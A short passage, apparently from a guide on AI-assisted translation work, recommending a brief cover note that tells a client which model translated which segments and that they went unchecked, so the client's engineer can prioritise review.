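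The cover note can be much shorter: "Claude Haiku 5.5 translated 200 of the 1,000 segments, listed in the attached file. Neither the lead agent nor a person has checked them." For routine searches, one line per session naming the model and the number of searches would be enough. The pump company's engineer could read the cover note in a few seconds, open the list and start with the control tables.
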